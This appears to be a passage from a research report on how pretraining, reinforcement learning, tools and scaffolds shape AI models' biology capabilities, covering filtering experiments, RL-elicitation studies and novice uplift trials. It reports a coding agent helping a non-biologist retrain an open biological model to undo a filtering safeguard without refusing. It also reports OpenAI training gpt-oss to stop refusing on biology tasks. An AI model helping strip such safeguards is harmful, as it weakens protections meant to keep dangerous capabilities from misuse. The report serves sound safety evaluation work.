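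METR tested its changes on tasks it had not used while developing the scaffold. It warned that the tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would overstate the effect of OpenAI's training. A small team's modest effort is also weak evidence of what a large company could build. Still, the result suggests that once a developer has trained a model competently, outsiders will find it hard to add much with software alone. If so, a model released in 2025 was unlikely to become far more dangerous through a better scaffold, although an outsider who could train it further might add more.

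A laboratory experiment shows why access to a tool is not enough. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write code for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA assembly. A person photographed the robot's layout for the model, tried to run its code, and passed back any error messages. Once the code ran without errors, all three attempts produced the correct DNA.

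The same model had done worse on the simulated version of the task. It could have checked its code in the manufacturer's simulator, but Liu and colleagues think it did not always do so. With the real robot, the person kept running the code until no errors remained. A scaffold can make a model run such checks, and so can training that rewards finished work, so part of the benefit of tools depends on whether something makes the model use them properly.

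### Tools measured in training compute

Researchers have tried to put tools and training on one scale. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes a measure from an earlier report, now known as compute-equivalent gain. It is the number by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement that a tool, scaffold or round of fine-tuning provides. If a score rises by b points each time training compute doubles, an enhancement worth Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

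2^(Δ/b)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling adds five points on every test. The table applies this to browsing gains that OpenAI reported.

| Test | Gain from browsing | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in published protocols, deep research | 1 point | 1.15× |
| Practical know-how, deep research | 4 points | 1.7× |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 41 points | nearly 300× |

Giving a model a browser is therefore equivalent to almost no extra training or to an enormous training run, depending on the test. A proper calculation would need a separate value of b for each test, and those values are hard to estimate because developers rarely train the same model at several sizes and publish the scores.

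The choice of test matters for Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute but tracked later improvements by elapsed time. Anthropic could have used a single rule by converting the gain from tools into an equivalent amount of compute, but it would have had to choose a test for the conversion. On general knowledge questions, adding a search engine would have been enough to require a new assessment, whereas on protocol troubleshooting it would have counted as almost no added compute.

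### Agents and biological software in 2026

By 2026 evaluators were giving an agent a computer with scientific software and checking whether it finished a job. This was closer to what tools are for than asking a question and allowing a search.

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, built three such tasks, each combining biology with programming. They ran eight models ten times on each task. They also recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python, gave them up to five hours a task, and did not allow AI help. The experts' average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model beat the median expert on every task, and some models had perfect scores on the two tasks with well-documented methods. The models did worse on the third, which has no published method.

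The third task is hard to interpret because several of the strongest models refused every attempt. The human scores also reflect programming ability, since some experts made mistakes in biology and others in their code. Models had improved most at software by then. The tasks also resemble those on which reinforcement learning works best, because a program can check the result. The agents' lead may come as much from training on code as from any progress in biology.

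These tasks also had no version without tools, so the scores do not show how much the tools added. That comparison may not make much sense here, because a model that cannot run code can still write a script but cannot see the error messages and fix the errors, and jobs that consist of operating software cannot be done without it.

SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's 2026 models show rapid progress on such work. In April, SecureBio found that a pre-release GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. It matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks above without setting a record. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published that summer, the newer model did much harder work. It rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and recovered 82% of their reported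 performance on average. A year earlier, ChatGPT agent had failed to install one such tool.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on World-Class Biology both with and without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, nine points above GPT-5.5. The scaffold made no visible difference, so the gain came from the model. For questions with written answers, the 2026 evidence therefore looks like the evidence from 2025.

Outside groups have concentrated on agents combined with specialised biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, warns that the two together may have abilities that evaluators miss when they test either alone. The concern is that an agent could choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs for someone without the training to do so. RAND, a policy research organisation, has begun to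 test the early steps, including whether agents pick suitable tools for a task. The Forum cites that work as evidence that agents can already select and operate some tools, but its warnings about complete workflows are mostly forecasts.

In a case study in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested whether a coding agent could help someone retrain an open biological model to undo a safeguard that its developers had created by filtering the training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, did the work with Claude Code over one weekend for about $760, and the agent never refused. An expert had taken several weeks to do something similar.

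The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because Lukosiute could use published training code that the expert did not have. The retrained model improved clearly on data it had trained on, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues judged the actual risk low because better models were already public. The result also comes from one skilled engineer working for one weekend, not from a controlled trial. It does show that agents can add to the danger by changing the tools as well as using them, which question-and-answer tests would miss entirely.

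How much coding agents help to build biological models may depend more on data than on code. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. A coding agent can cut the cost of building such a model, but it cannot easily replace the experiments behind the data. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, though they expect this to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

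## Training experiments on open models

Researchers who train their own models can change one stage and hold the rest fixed, which is impossible when comparing released products. Few groups publish such experiments. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, told Fortune (2025) that the work costs too much for most academic and nonprofit groups, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford it but say little about their pretraining. Most of the published experiments therefore use models far smaller than Claude Opus 4 or o3. The results fairly consistently show that reinforcement learning achieves much more on a well-pretrained base and cannot easily supply facts missing from the base model's training data.

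### Taking hazardous biology out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a family of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology that might help someone build a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

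O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

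| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice, 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | – |

Filtering removed 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the multiple-choice version and all of it on the harder version. It barely changed general ability.

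O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on 305 million tokens about the subject, but the models still strongly resisted relearning it. Protections added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred such steps. This difference suggests that later safety training mostly hides knowledge stored during pretraining, whereas filtering leaves much less knowledge to uncover.

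The later training used too little text for the test to be conclusive. If the removed documents were of average length, the strictest filter took out about 42 billion tokens, and the later training used less than 1% as much text. Much of what the filter removed was harmless biology, but the test still doesn't show how the models would respond to a much larger effort. O'Brien and colleagues point out that good data of this kind is expensive to collect.

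Supplying the information in the prompt undid most of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of the right paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them, which a model with a search tool relies on. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may offer little uplift in such cases, because a person could run the same search.

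Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, radiological and nuclear material as well as biology. They reported that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. An unofficial summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. If the questions had four options, chance would be 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by a third. The absolute drop was small because the unfiltered model knew little of the harmful material to begin with.

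A milder reduction in biology data seems to have had no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general scores and had no such cut in pretraining. They first trained both models in the same way to stop refusing. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general scores would predict. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained specifically to test the reduction. But the result is plausible alongside *Deep Ignorance*, because most facts in the scientific literature appear many times, and halving the data leaves copies of nearly all of them.

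These experiments suggest that pretraining is the most likely source of a model's biological facts, but they provide much less evidence about the source of skills such as planning or checking one's own work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small share of documents contains it. They note that other groups had less success when they filtered out toxic text to make models behave better.

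### Training gpt-oss on biology with a browser

Wallace and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the pretrained model fixed and adding reinforcement learning. Anyone can modify an open-weight model after release, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could make gpt-oss. The team started from a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used OpenAI's own training system to reward it for completing biology tasks using a web browser. The same run trained it not to refuse.

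Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the retrained model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained one scored above the expert baseline. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the retrained model still scored below the experts, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness.

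| Comparison | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 without refusals, OpenAI's test of practical know-how | One point higher |
| o3 without refusals, OpenAI's other biology tests | Lower on all |
| o3, average of four SecureBio tests | About the same |
| DeepSeek R1 with browsing, average of four SecureBio tests | Roughly 3 to 5 points higher |

OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would also stay below it, even if an attacker retrained the model. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because by then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High even though it was close to o3 in capability. Nobody could locate the threshold precisely, and the retrained gpt-oss was a few points from it.

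The experiment measures only the effect of the last increment of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of it before release, and Wallace and colleagues expected targeted gains for that reason. They also combined biology practice with browsing practice, so the result does not separate the two. Still, a strong team with a large budget worked intensively on later training and tools, and the model performed close to o3, which had the advantage of a different base model and its own training. The model's weakness on protocols may come from the base model's limited knowledge or, equally, from the difficulty of writing biology problems that a program can mark.

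Wallace and colleagues had the model answer several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve results on the know-how questions or protocol troubleshooting either. Majority voting helps when a model usually gets a question right, but not when it lacks the fact it needs.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute on this question that April. They compared base models with versions that had received reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or questions about images, and gave both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

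pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The base model solves each problem 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Model | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that the trained models did much better than the base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score at 256 attempts fell.

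To check whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one chain of steps was sound. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, makes a model find good reasoning more often but does not give it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did raise the whole curve, which fits this conclusion because the student sees solutions it could not have produced.

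A rise in success rate from 2% to 90% matters greatly for safety even if the model has gained no new ability. Anthropic preferred average scores to the best of 30 attempts because extra answers are of little use to someone who cannot tell which is right. So even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning could push a model past a threshold that its base model had not reached in practice.

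They may not be right in general. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reviews several studies that found real gains on artificial puzzles the base model could not solve, including one in which models learned to combine functions in unfamiliar ways. (This Yue is a different researcher.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, given the right sequence of problems.

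Zhang and colleagues argued that both sides had measured correctly but under different conditions. They pretrained small models, with 100 million weights, on arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They generated all the training text themselves, so they knew exactly what it contained. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

On problems of a length the model had already seen, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but left the score at 128 attempts unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the score at 128 attempts also rose, by up to 42%, provided that the practice problems, at 11 to 14 operations, were slightly longer than those the model had seen. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Standard mathematics tests mostly fall within what a base model has already covered,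 which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new ability on them.

They also tested how much pretraining on a topic reinforcement learning needs to work. The models learned long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another. When this second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, later reinforcement learning failed to extend the skill to it. At 1% it succeeded, even for problems of 20 operations. A base model needs some pretraining on the basics of a subject, but a small number of examples may be enough.

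If biology works in a similar way, a model that had read ordinary virology could learn through reinforcement learning to combine facts over many steps without having read a complete worked example, but a model trained with virology filtered out would lack the facts to combine. Nobody has run that experiment with biology, and arithmetic is an easier case because every step follows from a few rules.

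### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Reinforcement learning needs a prepared base model because it works by strengthening successful attempts, so the model must already succeed sometimes. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each practice problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, about 57% of the problems produce at least one success. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the training run has almost nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

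Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, observed this condition begin to hold during one model's pretraining. They used OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). They gave each checkpoint the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers.

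Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 0.4 points after 34 billion tokens of pretraining and by 79.5 points after 3,896 billion. Individual runs from the later checkpoint finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. That checkpoint had scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning, so anyone testing it then would have concluded that it could not do arithmetic.

In another comparison, two checkpoints both scored 3.5%, and the same training raised them to 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. A developer that finds a low score when testing a base model for dangerous abilities therefore learns little about what a short period of further training might produce.

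Mao and colleagues also gave rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Early checkpoints gained nothing. Just after the start of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more carefully chosen text, the average gain was 26.8 points. This result is unstable, since four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the gain, and the average effect across mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. But where gains do occur, the rewards cannot have taught the model how to get the right answer, so it must have drawn on something it had already learned, prompted by the question itself.

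The point in pretraining at which reinforcement learning starts to work depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could bring OLMo-2 to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. A company that sees large gains in code therefore cannot infer that its model is equally ready for reinforcement learning in virology.

For the size of the interaction, the best source is Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They chose chess because a program can judge every move and because small models play it passably, which made it affordable to run 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Within the range they tested, the results fit a simple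 law:

R = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference value for C. Under the function f, a model with a lower loss solves more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This relationship was very strong, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. The slope g is how many points each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds to R, and it grows with the amount of text used in pretraining.

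Pretraining therefore raises both the score a model starts from and the points it gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, is 4 points for a lightly pretrained model and 7 for a heavily pretrained one. A hundredfold increase then adds 8 points to the first model's score and 14 to the second's. This experiment supports the point of the earlier invented example, that the credit each stage gets depends on the order in which the stages are counted. The law is also consistent with the finding that o3 far outscored GPT-4o although their base models had nearly the same loss, because it ties loss to the final score only when the amount of reinforcement learning is the same.

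Shen and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At small budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining. The share for reinforcement learning should rise as the budget grows, and for a model with 20 million weights it rose from 5% to 32%. A developer that had pretrained heavily and done little reinforcement learning, which fairly describes OpenAI before o1, would therefore gain most from doing more reinforcement learning.

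Experiments with chess gave mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities or elicits existing ones. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought forward correct moves to which the model had given less than a 5% chance, and sometimes made the model more confident in wrong moves. This mixture explains why the larger models' single-attempt scores climbed while their scores with many attempts hardly rose. Whether a move with a 1% chance counts as an existing capability depends partly on the definition.

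Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a language model of 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. Across 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, longer pretraining again led to higher scores after reinforcement learning and faster improvement during it. They warn that the slope estimates break down when a test becomes too easy, so the law applies only to a limited range of scales.

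### Agentic skill before later training

Mathematics and chess are quite different from the long computer tasks on which the 2025 models improved most. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured how well base models do such tasks. Base models do not follow instructions, so they presented each task as a partial log of an agent's work, with the first few steps taken from a competent model, and let the base model continue it.

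Six open base models solved between 4% and 39% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified on one attempt. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations of a Chinese model family, were at opposite ends of that range, although the versions tested are similar in size. Better pretraining had greatly improved agentic skill without a much larger model.

Qin and colleagues also followed their own model through five stages of pretraining. The largest jump, from 10.2% to 27.3%, came in the stage when they added records of agents at work and increased the length of text the model could handle. They made both changes at once, so either or both could have caused the jump. Within that stage, scores on conventional tests of knowledge and reasoning barely moved while agentic scores kept rising.

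Later training then raised the scores again:

| Model | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 8 attempts | After later training, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

Later training seems to have drawn out abilities that Qwen3.5's base model already had, since the base model solved more problems in eight attempts than the finished model did in one. The trained version of MiMo solved far more problems in one attempt than its base model did in eight. That is harder to explain without some new ability, though the base model might have closed the gap with a hundred attempts. Much of the change in both models was in reliability. MiMo's base model submitted a finished solution in 27% of its runs, and the trained version did so in 89%.

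The base and trained models used different scaffolds, so the gains cannot be attributed to training alone. Qin and colleagues found that one base model solved 4% of a sample of problems when required to write in a strict data format, and 33% with a looser format. A scaffold that suits the base model poorly can therefore inflate the apparent gain from later training, as it can for reasoning.

The experiment also makes the stages harder to separate. Records of agents at work usually come from models that have already had reinforcement learning. If a developer pretrains a new model on these records, the new base model can pick up abilities that the earlier model gained in later training, and tests of the base model will make those abilities look like products of pretraining alone. This probably matters more for models of 2026 than for those of 2024 and early 2025, when such records were scarcer.

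### From small open models to frontier systems

The difference in scale is large. The table compares the experiments with 10²⁶ operations, the trigger in the California and New York laws. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six operations per weight per token. *Deep Ignorance* reports its own figure, as does the chess paper.

| Experiment | Pretraining operations, largest model | Times smaller than 10²⁶ |
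|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, arithmetic | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 17 million |
| Shen and colleagues, chess | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 million |
| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 80,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered biology | 3.1 × 10²² | 3,200 |
| Mao and colleagues, OLMo-2 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 600 |

The finding that reinforcement learning depends on good pretraining is the one most likely to hold at frontier scale. It appeared in chess, in mathematics and in OLMo-2, and larger models also need some successful attempts to learn from. Frontier base models were probably good enough for reinforcement learning in most subjects well before 2024. That would help explain why reasoning training produced gains so quickly once OpenAI applied it in earnest, and it would make the speed of those gains poor evidence that pretraining had contributed little. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show that later training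 can produce a large gain at a much greater scale, but both share the same pretraining, so they don't show how the gain depends on it.

Filtering will probably become less effective as models grow. A small model trained without the key documents lacks the facts in them, but a larger one might work out a missing fact from general biology that no sensible filter would remove. Anthropic has developed GRAM, an experimental method for restricting access to dangerous abilities, and warned that some may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. O'Brien also predicted on LessWrong that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". *Deep Ignorance* may therefore overstate how much a frontier model's dangerous knowledge depends on particular training documents.

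The main weakness of the claim that reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability is that it rests on short training runs. Mao and colleagues used 500 steps, and one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832. For some models, frontier developers have since spent nearly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model could exceed its base model's abilities through much longer training, or through practice in which it acts and sees the consequences. Frontier developers adopted both, so the open-model results are least informative about the kind of training that produced ChatGPT agent.

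Scaling up the controlled experiments would not show how much training improves biology capabilities, because nearly all of them use tasks that a program can mark and report gains on the same kind of task. The exception is the gpt-oss run, which trained a strong model directly on biology. That model remained furthest below the experts on protocol troubleshooting, the test closest to advising someone at a laboratory bench.

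## Trials with human participants

Question sets and training experiments measure what a model can do, but Anthropic and OpenAI both define their main biological thresholds by what a novice can do with a model's help. Higher scores therefore matter for these thresholds only if the person using the model can also do more. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this with models from mid-2025. In one, novices working at a computer did several times better with models than with internet search alone, but in the other, novices in a laboratory rarely completed a full sequence of tasks, with or without models.

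### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some Python experience did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Everyone could search the web, and those working with models could also consult several of them, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

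Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The 4.16-fold gain that Zhang and colleagues report (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is in the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
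| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| DNA design by code, one task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The question sets also relied on just ten novices, some of whom may have had experience testing or prompting language models.

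Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each score about 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test by themselves, but novices who could consult them scored only about two thirds of that. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave them different answers. Novices with models clearly beat the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, where a few participants had found the questions posted online.

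Models did not help participants with the long-form virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper, which left less for a model to contribute. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is the least reliable of the set.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the laboratory study as a randomised controlled trial, assigning people to groups by chance so that any later difference between the groups should come from the models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 had the internet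 without AI. The other 77 had both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' biological filters switched off.

The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the methods, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

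Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

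Results on the separate tasks were somewhat better for the models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Since the team tested four tasks, chance alone would produce at least one gap that strong about a fifth of the time. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. That is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

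Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading of the trial is probably that the models helped modestly. Anthropic had measured an uplift of 2.53× in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, one of the models available in Hong's trial, but the planning trial scored written plans.

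The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted in a survey beforehand that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of their biological risk estimates narrowed notably after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They also associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

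### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from how well the internet groups performed. A web search helps little with SecureBio's virology questions, and the internet group scored only about 5% on them, which left a lot of room for models to do better. In the laboratory, the internet group had videos, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and more than half of them learned to grow cells. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

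Hands-on work also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Ho and Berg noted this gap in June 2025, before the laboratory trial began. Many sceptics think the need for tacit knowledge protects the world from novices with chatbots. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), by SecureBio scientists, disagrees and calls inexperience a weak security strategy. The trial gives some support to both sides, since beginners found growing cells easier than its designers had expected, but almost none completed the whole sequence.

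Bad advice was another cause, and later evidence has made this clearer. Participants chose the right DNA pieces from a list at a computer, where models ought to help most. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group appeared to have chosen correctly but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reexamined the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had reached the hands-on step with a combination and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

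The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The recount still weakens the idea that practical skill was the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

Deferring to a model helped novices in the study that used question sets, but might not have in the laboratory study. On the question sets, the models were right more often than the novices. In the laboratory, the models often proposed the wrong materials, and beginners had little basis for noticing. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

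Results for writing a plan and for carrying it out have differed elsewhere too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the laboratory result alongside a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. That figure is close to the 4.16 from the computer study.

### Smaller trials and experienced users

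Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had run a much smaller laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a standard three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Five had the reasoning model o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Staff helped anyone who got stuck. Three people in the o1 group and one in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

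The pilot is more useful for its advice on design. Most of the control group eventually completed the task, so Romero-Severson and colleagues considered it too easy and recommended one that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core sequence was nearly that difficult, and too few people in either group completed it for a useful comparison. A hard task reveals help only if the help is large enough to get people to the end. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would avoid much of this problem.

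People trained in biology have gained from models in written tests. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, similar experts averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one, though even the best plans were not fully viable. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, experts gained more than students, but neither group's gain was statistically significant.

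By mid-2026, no published trial had measured the uplift that models give experts in a laboratory. This gap is serious because the higher thresholds at both companies concern help to experts, and the experts in OpenAI's sessions with ChatGPT agent had expected people with some laboratory experience to benefit most. Such people already have the manual skill that novices lack, and they can spot bad advice. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that trials with experts are harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

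### When models pass the tests

Before these trials, developers relied mostly on question sets. Ho and Berg had argued that a model that does badly on such sets probably adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous, because answering questions leaves out most of what makes real laboratory work difficult. The sets also provide almost no evidence about whether someone could obtain a suitable laboratory, another obstacle that sceptics stress. And because developers publish few details of their private tests, outsiders often cannot tell what a score on them measures.

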